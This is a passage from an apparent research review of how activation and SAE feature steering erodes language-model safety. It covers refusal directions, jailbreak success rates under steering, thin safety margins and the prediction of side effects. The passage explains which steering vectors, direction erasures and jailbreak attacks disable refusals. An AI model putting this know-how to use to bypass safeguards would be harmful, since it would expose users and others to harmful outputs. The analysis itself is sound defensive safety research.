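| Model | Safe requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
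| Llama 3.1 8B | +4 to +10 | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 (from 97) | −30 to −19 (from 55) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4 to +10 | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 (from 88) | −18 to −5 (from 60) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 (from 95) | −15 to −8 (from 92) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +9 to +18 | −1 to 0 | +4 (from 92) | −16 to −10 (from 60) |

Safety against jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Llama 3.1 8B, Goyal and Daumé report a drop of 35 to 55 per cent relative to the unsteered score, or 19 to 30 points. Safety fell even though they had designed the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests, which for most methods meant including such refusals in the training examples. Results were similar overall when they left those examples out.

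Steering left general abilities mostly intact. The 29-point loss on Qwen came from one method, which optimises the vector directly to produce the desired answers, and the other four lowered that model's score by at most 3 points. But the tests could easily miss moderate damage. With 500 MMLU questions, a change of about 6 points can arise by chance. Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K even before steering, mainly because it did not follow the required answer format, so steering could not lower its score. When Goyal and Daumé graded the format more leniently, they found similar results with and without steering.

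Safety scores started near the top of the scale for plain harmful requests and near the middle for jailbroken ones, so the same push could lower them by very different amounts. One way to allow for this, based on the toy calculation, is to convert each score into a margin in standard deviations. The linear probe is a steering method that takes its vector from a classifier trained to tell wanted and unwanted responses apart. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered safety scores by 10 points on plain requests and 30 on jailbroken ones. In standard deviations, the shifts are 0.75 and 0.80, so the threefold difference almost disappears.

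For the method that subtracts average activations, the losses were 4 and 28 points, or 0.41 and 0.74 standard deviations. Measuring in standard deviations reduces the difference from sevenfold to less than twofold, though a loss of 4 points is small enough to be uncertain. On Gemma, safety rose by 4 points on plain requests and fell by at least 10 with jailbreaks, and a change of scale can't explain opposite effects. The starting points therefore account for much of the gap, and jailbreaks probably account for some of it too.

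These vectors were meant to make the models more willing to answer, so the results are weak evidence about steering with an unrelated SAE feature. The weakness also appeared outside refusals, when Goyal and Daumé steered models to favour a supplied document over their own memory. Llama 3.1 8B still answered about as well without a document, with changes between −6 and +3 points. With a distracting document, steering lowered its accuracy by 21 to 25 points, from 46 per cent.

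### Safety benchmarks that disagree

"Safety" covers several scores, which may not change together. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied persona vectors, which are dense vectors for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Their safety results concern steering during training, not while the model answers. They added the vector while fine-tuning a model on examples of the trait, so that training would shift the model's weights less toward the trait, and removed the vector before testing.

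They measured safety with StrongREJECT, the unsafe prompts from XSTest, and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests with its own classifier. The table compares results without steering to results at the strongest setting for sycophancy. Figures are percentages, and higher means less safe.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 → 11.9 | not stated | 8.5 → about 6.5 |
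| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 → 14 | 17 → 5 | slight rise |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 → 48 | 67 → 61 | 42 → 59 |

On each model, at least two benchmark scores moved in opposite directions. MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points in any series of steering strengths. Qwen 14B showed a safety gain on StrongREJECT but a large loss on XSTest, so a developer who ran only one of these benchmarks would have missed the other effect.

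Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and reported no confidence intervals. The changes on Llama are small enough that another training run might reverse them, but the 17-point rise on Qwen 14B is harder to attribute to chance.

The vector for inventing facts had a much larger effect, and it improved safety. HarmBench attack success fell from 61 to 22 per cent on Llama, from 72 to 4 per cent on the smaller Qwen model and from 91 to 6 per cent on the larger one. The models still showed the trait in at least 70 per cent of cases, so steering changed safety more than it changed the trait it targeted.

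Without steering, the models fine-tuned on invented facts had a far higher HarmBench attack success rate than those fine-tuned on sycophancy, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may mainly have counteracted this damage. The result supports the claim that safety can change while MMLU scores do not. It also shows that steering can improve safety, which experiments that start from zero harmful compliance cannot detect.

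### Changes from inserting the SAE

Passing a model's activations through an SAE can change its safety scores even without steering. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, without changing any features or adding back the reconstruction error.

Inserting the SAE lowered attack success on plain harmful requests for five of the six models in the main test. On Gemma 2 9B it fell from 29.6 to 1.8 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 18.8 to 26.1 per cent, although with about 218 requests a rise of this size could be chance. The SAE also made Llama more resistant to GCG's attack strings. Strings optimised against the unmodified model succeeded in 49.5 per cent of attempts on that model and 22.5 per cent with the SAE in place.

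The effect also depended on the judge. Saiyed and colleagues used three methods to score answers to a separate set of 1,500 jailbreak prompts. Inserting an SAE lowered average attack success from 23 to 16 per cent according to the HarmBench classifier. According to WildGuard's classifier, it fell from 45 to 41 per cent, which was within the margin of error. A search for refusal phrases gave a rate of 96 to 97 per cent with or without the SAE. The choice of judge changed the measured rate far more than the SAE did.

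Saiyed and colleagues present inserting the autoencoder as a possible defence. The insertion also confounds steering experiments that do not add the reconstruction error back, since part of any safety gain or loss may come from the reconstruction rather than the steering. Some of the apparent gain could also reflect a general decline in the quality of the text, because these tests measured only harmful answers.

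SAE reconstruction error does not affect the main results on harmful compliance and refusal, because the experimenters either added the error back or steered without inserting the SAE. In experiments that omit the error, the right baseline is the model with the SAE inserted and no feature changed.

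## Explanations from how the model represents refusal

Two explanations for the safety side effects of steering are based on how a model represents refusal in its activations. The first is that a steering vector lowers safety to the extent that it points against a "refusal direction" in activation space. The second is that the model's safety margin is thin. On this view, the first few tokens of an answer determine whether the model refuses, and modest steering can move a harmful request into the region where the model treats requests as harmless. Most of the evidence for both explanations comes from dense steering vectors, and only part of it carries over to SAE features.

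### The refusal direction

The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations on the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they subtracted the averages:

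$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)}(\text{harmful}) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)}(\text{harmless}).$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and position. The team tested the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusals while having little effect on other behaviour.

Adding this vector at its own layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused before. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also found that adversarial strings like those GCG produces weaken the signal along this direction. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that such strings work by suppressing refusal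 features.

The harmful and harmless instructions differ both in content and in whether the model is about to refuse them. The direction obtained by comparing them could therefore represent the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture.

### Several directions with one effect

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two challenges to the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction tokens and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after them. Some jailbreaks stop the model from refusing even though its activations still mark the request as harmful.

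Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven refusal directions, each from 32 prompts of one kind and 32 harmless prompts. The kinds ranged from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

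The eleven directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. With each one, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as the team increased the steering strength. The directions differed mainly in whether the model refused by citing a policy, asking for missing information or politely deflecting.

Overlap between directions is part of the reason. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, steering along one also moves the activations half as far along the other. This overlap does not explain why nearly orthogonal directions behave alike. Joad and colleagues found a core of SAE features active in many kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one subject or style. Steering with the average decoder direction of ten refusal features produced the same trade-off as steering with a dense vector.

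Single features may vary more than such averages. The two refusal features that O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini differed widely in how many safe prompts they made the model refuse, so the choice of feature can still matter even if most refusal directions act like the same control.

Erasing a direction revealed more differences than adding one. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, the models almost stopped refusing harmful requests, but they still declined 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. A vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts evidently does not capture everything that makes a model refuse.

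### Features for harm and features for refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to separate the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They shortlisted the ten features in each layer whose decoder directions were closest to the refusal direction. From the combined shortlists, they kept the twenty features with the largest estimated effect on the first token of the answer.

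They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the team called these refusal features. They called the rest harm features because these appeared only for some subjects, such as drugs or violence.

Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Turning down a hundred times as many random features reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent. The harm features also had a much larger effect than the random ones on the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. These results support the idea that signs of harm in the request activate refusal features, which then make the answer likely to open with a refusal.

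Jailbreaks can weaken the link between harm features and refusal. Yeo and colleagues compared successful disguised requests with plain versions of the same requests. In Llama, the disguise lowered the activity of the refusal features by 40 per cent but that of the harm features by only 10 per cent. The harm features stayed mostly active, but they led to refusal less often. In Gemma, the activity of the refusal features fell by 73 per cent and that of the harm features by 49 per cent.

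The division into harm and refusal features is approximate. The team inferred each feature's role mainly from how many categories it appeared in. They also chose both groups from features close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed any feature that detects harm but isn't close to that direction.

Steering with an unrelated feature could in principle disrupt refusal at any step in the chain. It might keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, or directly change the opening of the answer. A harmful compliance rate would not distinguish these failures, though they would need different remedies.

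### Overlap with the refusal direction

Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the refusal direction scaled to length one. If a developer adds a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ with multiplier $m$, the activation's component along the refusal direction changes by

$$m\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} = m\,\|\mathbf{v}\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A vector with a negative cosine pushes against refusal, whatever behaviour it was meant to produce. A vector with a positive cosine should make the model refuse more, including when the request is harmless.

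*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests this on six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered towards nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination, a survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights, using vectors that were not meant to affect refusal. They computed each vector from multiple-choice questions, taking the average activations for answers that showed the behaviour and subtracting the average for answers that lacked it.

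They then ran the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. With the requests alone, changes were usually below 15 points, so the 38-point jump for Qwen 14B under "self-awareness" steering is an extreme case. The average change for that model, over all behaviours and steering strengths, was 3.3 points without a template and 20.6 with the more effective template.

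The meaning of a behaviour poorly predicted how steering towards it would affect attack success. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might expect of a more compliant model. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it, as did steering against LGBTQ rights. Reversing a steering vector roughly reversed its effect.

The cosine with the refusal direction predicted a vector's effect on attack success much better. For each vector, the researchers measured how fast attack success changed as they raised the multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5, then correlated this slope with the vector's cosine. A negative correlation means that vectors pointing against refusal made attacks more successful.

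| Model | Requests alone | Prefix-injection template | Refusal-suppression template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| Llama 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

In the one exception, Qwen 3B with prefix injection, steering changed attack success by only 1.4 points on average. That left little change for cosine similarity to predict, so the exception is not strong evidence against overlap.

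With prefix injection at a multiplier of 1.5, the fitted lines show that lowering a vector's cosine by 0.1 goes with a rise in attack success of about 5 points for Llama 7B, 19 for Qwen 7B, and 29 for Qwen 32B. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. However, the push also depends on the length of $\mathbf{v}$, which the regression leaves out. The lines could be steeper for larger models partly because their steering vectors are longer relative to the distance between refusal and compliance.

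Overlap also predicted over-refusal. On the Qwen models, "self-awareness" steering reduced refusals of harmless requests, while steering against LGBTQ rights increased them sharply. General damage to the models would not easily produce these opposite effects.

Still, the correlations near −0.9 are not conclusive, because each comes from only nine vectors, most of which fall into two groups, one that supports refusal and one that opposes it. When the researchers removed the refusal component from the vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. The cosine may predict this change so well because vectors that oppose the measured direction also oppose other directions that matter for refusal. If so, overlap with the measured direction is a good predictor of the change but only part of its cause.

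### Harmful SAE features with almost no overlap

All of these vectors were dense. The researchers expected the result to extend to SAE steering, since it also modifies the residual stream, but did not test this. Korznikov and colleagues compared single SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal direction. The 30 features that had produced the most harmful answers had almost no overlap with it, with an average cosine of 0.027 and a spread of 0.021.

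To judge how small that is, one needs to know what chance would produce. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length one, its squared components add up to 1, and each has the same expected value. The expected squared cosine between $\mathbf{u}$ and any fixed direction is therefore $1/4096$, which gives a typical cosine of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016 .$$

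The main experiments used steering vectors 0.75 times as long as the average activation. A random vector of this length moves the activation along the refusal direction by about $0.75 \times 0.016$, or 1.2 per cent of the average activation length, and is as likely to move it towards refusal as away from it. Even the most strongly opposed of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about −0.05 with the refusal direction, and would shift the activation away from refusal by just under 4 per cent of that length.

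The appendix lists cosines with the refusal direction for seven of the most harmful features, ranging from −0.022 to 0.024, about what random directions would give. The average over all 30 features is 0.027, which is slightly higher than chance would explain but corresponds to a shift of only 2 per cent. Its sign is also hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues describe the refusal direction as a vector that bypasses safety when added, whereas adding Arditi and colleagues' vector causes refusals. If Korznikov and colleagues reversed the sign, the harmful features lean very slightly against refusal; otherwise they lean slightly towards it.

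Two other results give a rough idea of how large a shift must be to affect refusal. Joad and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B by shifting its activations by 2.5 along refusal directions at layer 16, a size chosen to make the model refuse at least 90 per cent of harmful prompts. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, an activation at layer 15 had a length of about 17. The shift used to control refusal was therefore around 15 per cent of the activation's length, seven times the average shift from the harmful SAE features and twelve times that from a random direction. The comparison mixes two model versions, and the shift needed to cause a refusal may differ from the one needed to prevent it. But it suggests that direct overlap is too small to explain most of the harmful answers.

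Allowing for several refusal directions only partly closes the gap. If refusal occupies $k$ independent directions, a random push moves the activation within their space by about $0.75\sqrt{k/4096}$ of its length. With eleven directions, the shift is about 4 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent would take about 160 directions, and the push would be spread over all of them instead of concentrated against refusal.

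The test by Korznikov and colleagues has two limits. First, they steered at layer 19 but do not say which layer the refusal direction came from. Yeo and colleagues found that layer 11 gave the best direction for the same model, and a direction that controls refusal at layer 11 may represent something different at layer 19. Second, the test covers only the most harmful features. Correlating cosine similarity with harmful compliance over all 1,000 features would be more sensitive and would match the test on dense vectors.

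The difference between the two results is plausible. A dense vector is the average difference between the model's activations on two kinds of text, and that difference can easily include a refusal component. Goodfire's SAE gives "brand identity" its own decoder direction, and most pairs of directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Overlap with refusal probably matters more when a developer steers many SAE features at once by amounts computed from contrasting prompts, because the result is a dense vector. It also matters, by design, for refusal features. But it does not explain why the modal verbs feature did the most harm.

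### A thin safety margin

Slight steering can have a large effect on refusal if the model was already close to answering. *Steering Externalities* develops this explanation for a setting where a developer steers a model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it prompts. Its experiments steered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B with two kinds of dense vector computed from harmless data.

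The compliance vector was meant to reduce needless refusals. To build it, the team paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. They added the vector at nine layers.

The JSON vector was meant to make the model write in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. It is the average difference between activations for 400 questions with and without a request for JSON. Instead of a fixed push, the team adjusted each activation at one layer so that its component along the vector's direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ matched the average $\bar z$ for prompts that ask for JSON:

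$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\bar z - \mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}} .$$

This has the same form as clamping an SAE feature, but with a simple projection in place of the encoder. It is therefore one of the dense methods closest to SAE steering in how it acts, though the team found the direction differently.

Both vectors had their intended effects but also reduced refusals of harmful requests. The table gives percentages without and with steering. The harmful requests come from SorryBench, and a small classifier identified the refusals.

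| Model | Harmless requests refused (compliance vector) | Valid JSON (JSON vector) | Harmful requests refused (compliance vector) | Harmful requests refused (JSON vector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9 → 6 | 61 → 74 | 85 → 79 | 85 → 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 → 0 | 63 → 69 | 25 → 11 | 25 → 23 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 → 1 | 69 → 81 | 85 → 53 | 85 → 70 |

The low starting figure for Llama 3 depends on the judge. A second judge, trained for SorryBench, scored the model at 86 per cent without steering and 30 per cent with the compliance vector. Both judges recorded a fall in refusals, but their estimates of the model's safety before steering differed widely.

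On 400 direct harmful requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised harmful answers from 2 to 38.5 per cent on Llama 3, and the JSON vector raised them from 0 to 11.5 per cent on Llama 2. Steering also raised the success rate of CoP, an automated jailbreak that adapts its prompts to the model's replies. On Llama 2, the rate rose from 77 per cent to 95 per cent with the compliance vector and 89 per cent with the JSON vector. Two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often with steering, but those results come from only 50 requests. The later abstract of *Steering Externalities*, in the ICML 2026 programme, extends the claim to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

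The compliance vector is weak evidence for a thin margin. It is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so it would be expected to reduce refusals of harmful requests too because of overlap. The JSON vector is a better test because file formats have no obvious connection with safety. But it might also overlap with the refusal direction, and the researchers' two analyses of the mechanism do not rule this out.

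### The first tokens of the answer

The first analysis builds on the hypothesis of Qi and colleagues (2024) that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the probability of the whole answer splits into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k}) ,$$

where $y_{\le k}$ stands for the first $k$ tokens. Once a model has begun with "I'm sorry", it will usually go on to refuse, and once it has begun with "Here are the steps", it will usually go on to answer. Steering could therefore make the model much less safe by changing only the opening.

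Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98 per cent of the time and gives a harmful answer in 80 per cent of the remaining cases. Its harmful compliance rate is 1.6 per cent. If steering reduces refusal openings to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 32 per cent.

To find out where steering acts, the researchers collected 125 harmful answers written by another model, Mistral 7B. They fed these to Llama 3 and Gemma one token at a time, with and without steering, and compared the models' predictions for each next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

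$$D_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{q_t(w)} ,$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two sets of predicted probabilities at position $t$. It is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. For both vectors, the divergence was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then settled quickly.

This fits the hypothesis, but the measure shows only how much the predictions changed, not whether they moved from refusing to answering. JSON steering would produce an early peak even if it had no effect on safety, because a JSON answer usually starts with a bracket instead of a word. It would be more direct to compare the probability that a response opens with a refusal, with and without steering. Yeo and colleagues used the probability of "I" in this way, although they changed harm features rather than features for an unrelated behaviour.

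Some evidence from SAE steering fits this explanation. The five harmful answers that Korznikov and colleagues published for the brand identity feature all begin with "Note" rather than a refusal such as "I can't". This is what one would expect if the feature changed the opening and the rest of the answer followed from it, though five examples chosen by the researchers cannot establish a mechanism. Anyone with access to the steered model could test this by supplying the start of a refusal and checking whether the model continues to refuse. If it does, steering weakens refusal mostly by changing the first tokens.

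### Moving harmful requests towards harmless ones

The second analysis in *Steering Externalities* examines how the model represents requests. In the unsteered Llama 3, a linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy at every layer. The researchers then plotted the layer 30 activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, and drew a line between the two groups. Under steering, 60.8 per cent of the harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the line with the compliance vector and 58.2 per cent with the JSON vector.

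These percentages are a poor guide to how often the model will comply. The paper calls the plots qualitative, since t-SNE does not preserve distances and the line exists only in the two-dimensional plot. The percentages also do not track behaviour. Nearly the same share of prompts crossed the line under both vectors, but on SorryBench the compliance vector lowered Llama 3's refusals by 14 points and the JSON vector by only 2. Applying the original classifier to the full activations would have been a better test.

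The researchers also describe the margin with a formula. In it, the model refuses when a harmfulness score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is high enough, and adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ changes the score by $\alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. This is the same overlap calculation, with a harmfulness direction $\mathbf{w}$ in place of the refusal direction. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since steering changes whether the model refuses when the overlap shifts the score enough to overcome the margin.

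Steering a single SAE feature is likely to produce only a small push along any one such direction, so the margin would have to be very thin. In the earlier toy calculation, the margin was 1.7 times the typical disturbance. If the only disturbance were the 1.2 per cent shift along the refusal direction, the margin would be 2 per cent of the activation's length, far below the 15 per cent push that controlled refusal in Llama 3. Some requests may well lie that close to the boundary, which would fit Llama's high compliance with requests about fraud, but a typical request is less likely to.

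The modal verbs feature is even harder to explain this way. Its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.005, so steering with it moved the activations along that direction by about 0.4 per cent of their length, a third of the typical shift from a random direction. Yet the feature broke 35 requests, while random directions broke fewer than five on average. A thin margin along the measured direction cannot explain this, because random directions would then have broken more requests than the feature did.

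The push may still affect refusal indirectly. Llama 3.1 8B has 13 more layers after layer 19, and they could turn a push that starts at right angles to the refusal direction into one that opposes it. Researchers could test this by steering with the feature at layer 19 and measuring activations along the refusal directions of later layers. If the refusal signal fell only on requests that the model stopped refusing under steering, refusal would still depend on that signal, and the cosine at layer 19 would have missed the effect. If the signal stayed intact while the model complied, the cause would have to lie outside the refusal direction.

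## Explanations from general disturbance and overlapping features

Steering with the modal verbs feature made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 35 harmful requests, although the feature's direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction. Two further explanations could account for such cases. The first is general disturbance. A large push produces activations unlike any that the model's later layers processed in training, so those layers do everything worse, including refusal. The second is that features overlap. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so pushing along one feature's direction also changes other features, some of which may matter for refusal.

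### Activations that no prompt produces

During training, each layer receives only the activations that earlier layers produce from text, so training does not control how it responds to other inputs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases a model of steering on this idea. The paper assumes that small steering changes keep activations near those seen in training, that larger changes move them further away, and that general ability declines with this distance.

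*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce, whether the steering vector is random or a difference between average activations. Because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, almost any change to an activation, however tiny, moves it to a point that none of them reaches. How much harm follows depends on how far the steered activation is from those that prompts can produce, which the theorem does not measure.

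*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's activations for concepts such as weekdays, then compares steering along that surface with steering in a straight line. Straight-line steering passed through regions far from the model's normal behaviour and produced less natural outputs. Adding a decoder direction also moves activations in a straight line, so it may have a similar effect, though less natural text is not necessarily less safe.

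A large push can also weaken everything else in the activation, whatever the added direction means. Before a layer computes anything, it rescales the activation vector to a standard length. A random push at a strength of 0.75 makes the activation a quarter longer, so rescaling leaves the original contents 20 per cent weaker. At a strength of 2, they are 55 per cent weaker.

### Testing the disturbance explanation

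If general disturbance were the whole explanation, random and meaningful directions should do about equal harm at the same strength. The average rates on Llama fit this, since the model complied with 4.6 per cent of harmful requests under both SAE features and random directions, though at slightly different layers. Individual directions fit less well, since the modal verbs feature led to compliance with more than seven times as many harmful requests as the average feature at the same strength.

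The general disturbance explanation fits dense vectors even less well. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success. A vector and its reverse have the same length, so they move the activation equally far. If disturbance alone caused the harm, both should be similarly harmful.

The explanation also predicts that harm grows with steering strength. It generally does, at least until the output turns to gibberish that the judge counts as safe, but almost any explanation would predict this. The shape of the curve is more informative. Llama's GSM8K score did not fall at a refusal clamp of 1.5 but had almost collapsed at 3. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) reports a more gradual decline when random vectors were added to Gemma 2 2B, with a judge's coherence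 score staying flat at first and then slowly falling. This pattern would appear if small departures from the model's usual activations did little harm. It would also appear if steering had to pass some threshold before it changed each answer.

Finally, if general disturbance causes the damage, the topic of the feature should matter little. In support of this, steering the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered benchmark scores about as much as steering the refusal feature did. However, clamping either of the model's two refusal features to 12 moves the activations about equally far, yet the model kept most of its accuracy in mathematics with one and lost more than half of it with the other. Topic is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Disturbance can explain this only if later layers are more sensitive to some directions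 than to others, and overlap between features gives a reason why they would be.

### How far steering one feature moves another

In Llama 3.1 8B, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. A typical SAE for this model has about 32,000 features, so many of their directions must overlap.

To estimate the consequences, let $u_j(\mathbf{x})$ be the value of feature $j$ at a later layer, as a function of the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the steered layer, with the prompt held fixed. Steering with feature $f$ adds $\alpha\mathbf{w}_f$ to $\mathbf{x}$. A Taylor expansion gives

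$$\Delta u_j = u_j(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{w}_f) - u_j(\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\,\nabla u_j(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{w}_f + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\mathbf{w}_f^{\top}H_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_f + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla u_j$ is the direction in which feature $j$ responds most strongly, and $H_j$ describes how that response curves. When $\alpha$ is small, the first term dominates:

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla u_j(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{w}_f .$$

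The simplest case has no layers between the steering and the encoder's reading. If the encoder reads feature $j$ along that feature's decoder direction, and the decoder directions of $f$ and $j$ both have length one, the estimate becomes $\alpha\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.2, a push of 10 along feature $f$ raises the encoder's reading for feature $j$ by 2. Feature $j$ may still stay at zero, because the SAE discards small readings.

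At later layers, the gradient includes the effects of all the layers in between, so two features that are orthogonal at the steered layer can still affect each other later. The same formula applies if $u_j$ is a refusal signal at a later layer, which is how the modal verbs feature might weaken refusal indirectly.

The first term doubles when the push doubles and changes sign when the push is reversed. The second quadruples when the push doubles and keeps its sign when the push is reversed, which is closer to what general disturbance predicts. Reversing dense vectors reversed their effects on attack success, so the first term seems to dominate there. Neither term is reliable for very strong steering, where SAE features switch on and off and higher-order terms matter.

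Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested overlap at the steered layer in *Look Before You Steer*. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and found the smallest push needed for each one to raise refusals by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, features whose 50 nearest neighbours had similar decoder directions tended to need a smaller push, with a rank correlation of −0.55. The neighbours of easily steered features were also 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the chosen features. This fits the idea that pushing one feature also pushes neighbours that promote refusal.

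The relationship was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict how hard the responsive features had to be pushed. The team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed about four in ten. They did not measure side effects, which crowding could increase or reduce. A crowded feature needs a smaller push, but that push moves more neighbouring features.

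### Predicting side effects before steering

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, June 2026) measured these unintended movements and tested whether properties of the feature can predict them. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added one copy of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. For each feature, the passages included some where it was strongly active, some chosen at random and some where it was weak or inactive.

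Duan then recorded the change $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ in the logits for passage $i$. Logits are the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The stability of a feature over $n$ passages is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i,\ \overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}})\big| ,$$

where the bar marks the average change. A feature scores 1 if its effects all lie along one line, and much lower if they point in unrelated directions. A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so it also penalises effects that reverse between passages.

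Collateral spread measures how many other features move. A second SAE, at a later layer, supplies a fixed panel $P$ of frequently active features. With $\Delta u_{i,j}$ for the change in feature $j$ on passage $i$,

$$C_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|\Delta u_{i,j}|>0.05\,\big], \qquad E_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i\| , \qquad \tilde C_f = \frac{C_f}{E_f} .$$

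Dividing by $E_f$, the average size of the effect on the logits, adjusts for stronger interventions causing more change overall. The count includes both wanted and unwanted changes, so if steering with a feature for the Eiffel Tower also activates one for Paris, that activation counts as collateral.

The predictors come from the SAE's weights and from ordinary runs of the model. They include how crowded the decoder directions are, how often a feature is active, which other features are active with it, and its direct-logit footprint (the effect its direction would have on the logits if no layers came in between). Duan fitted a linear model to these statistics, leaving out how strongly a feature is normally active, and tested its predictions on features not used in the fit. The table gives rank correlations.

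| Model | Predicting signed stability | Predicting number of features moved | Strongest single predictor of a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding, for features moved (0.47) |
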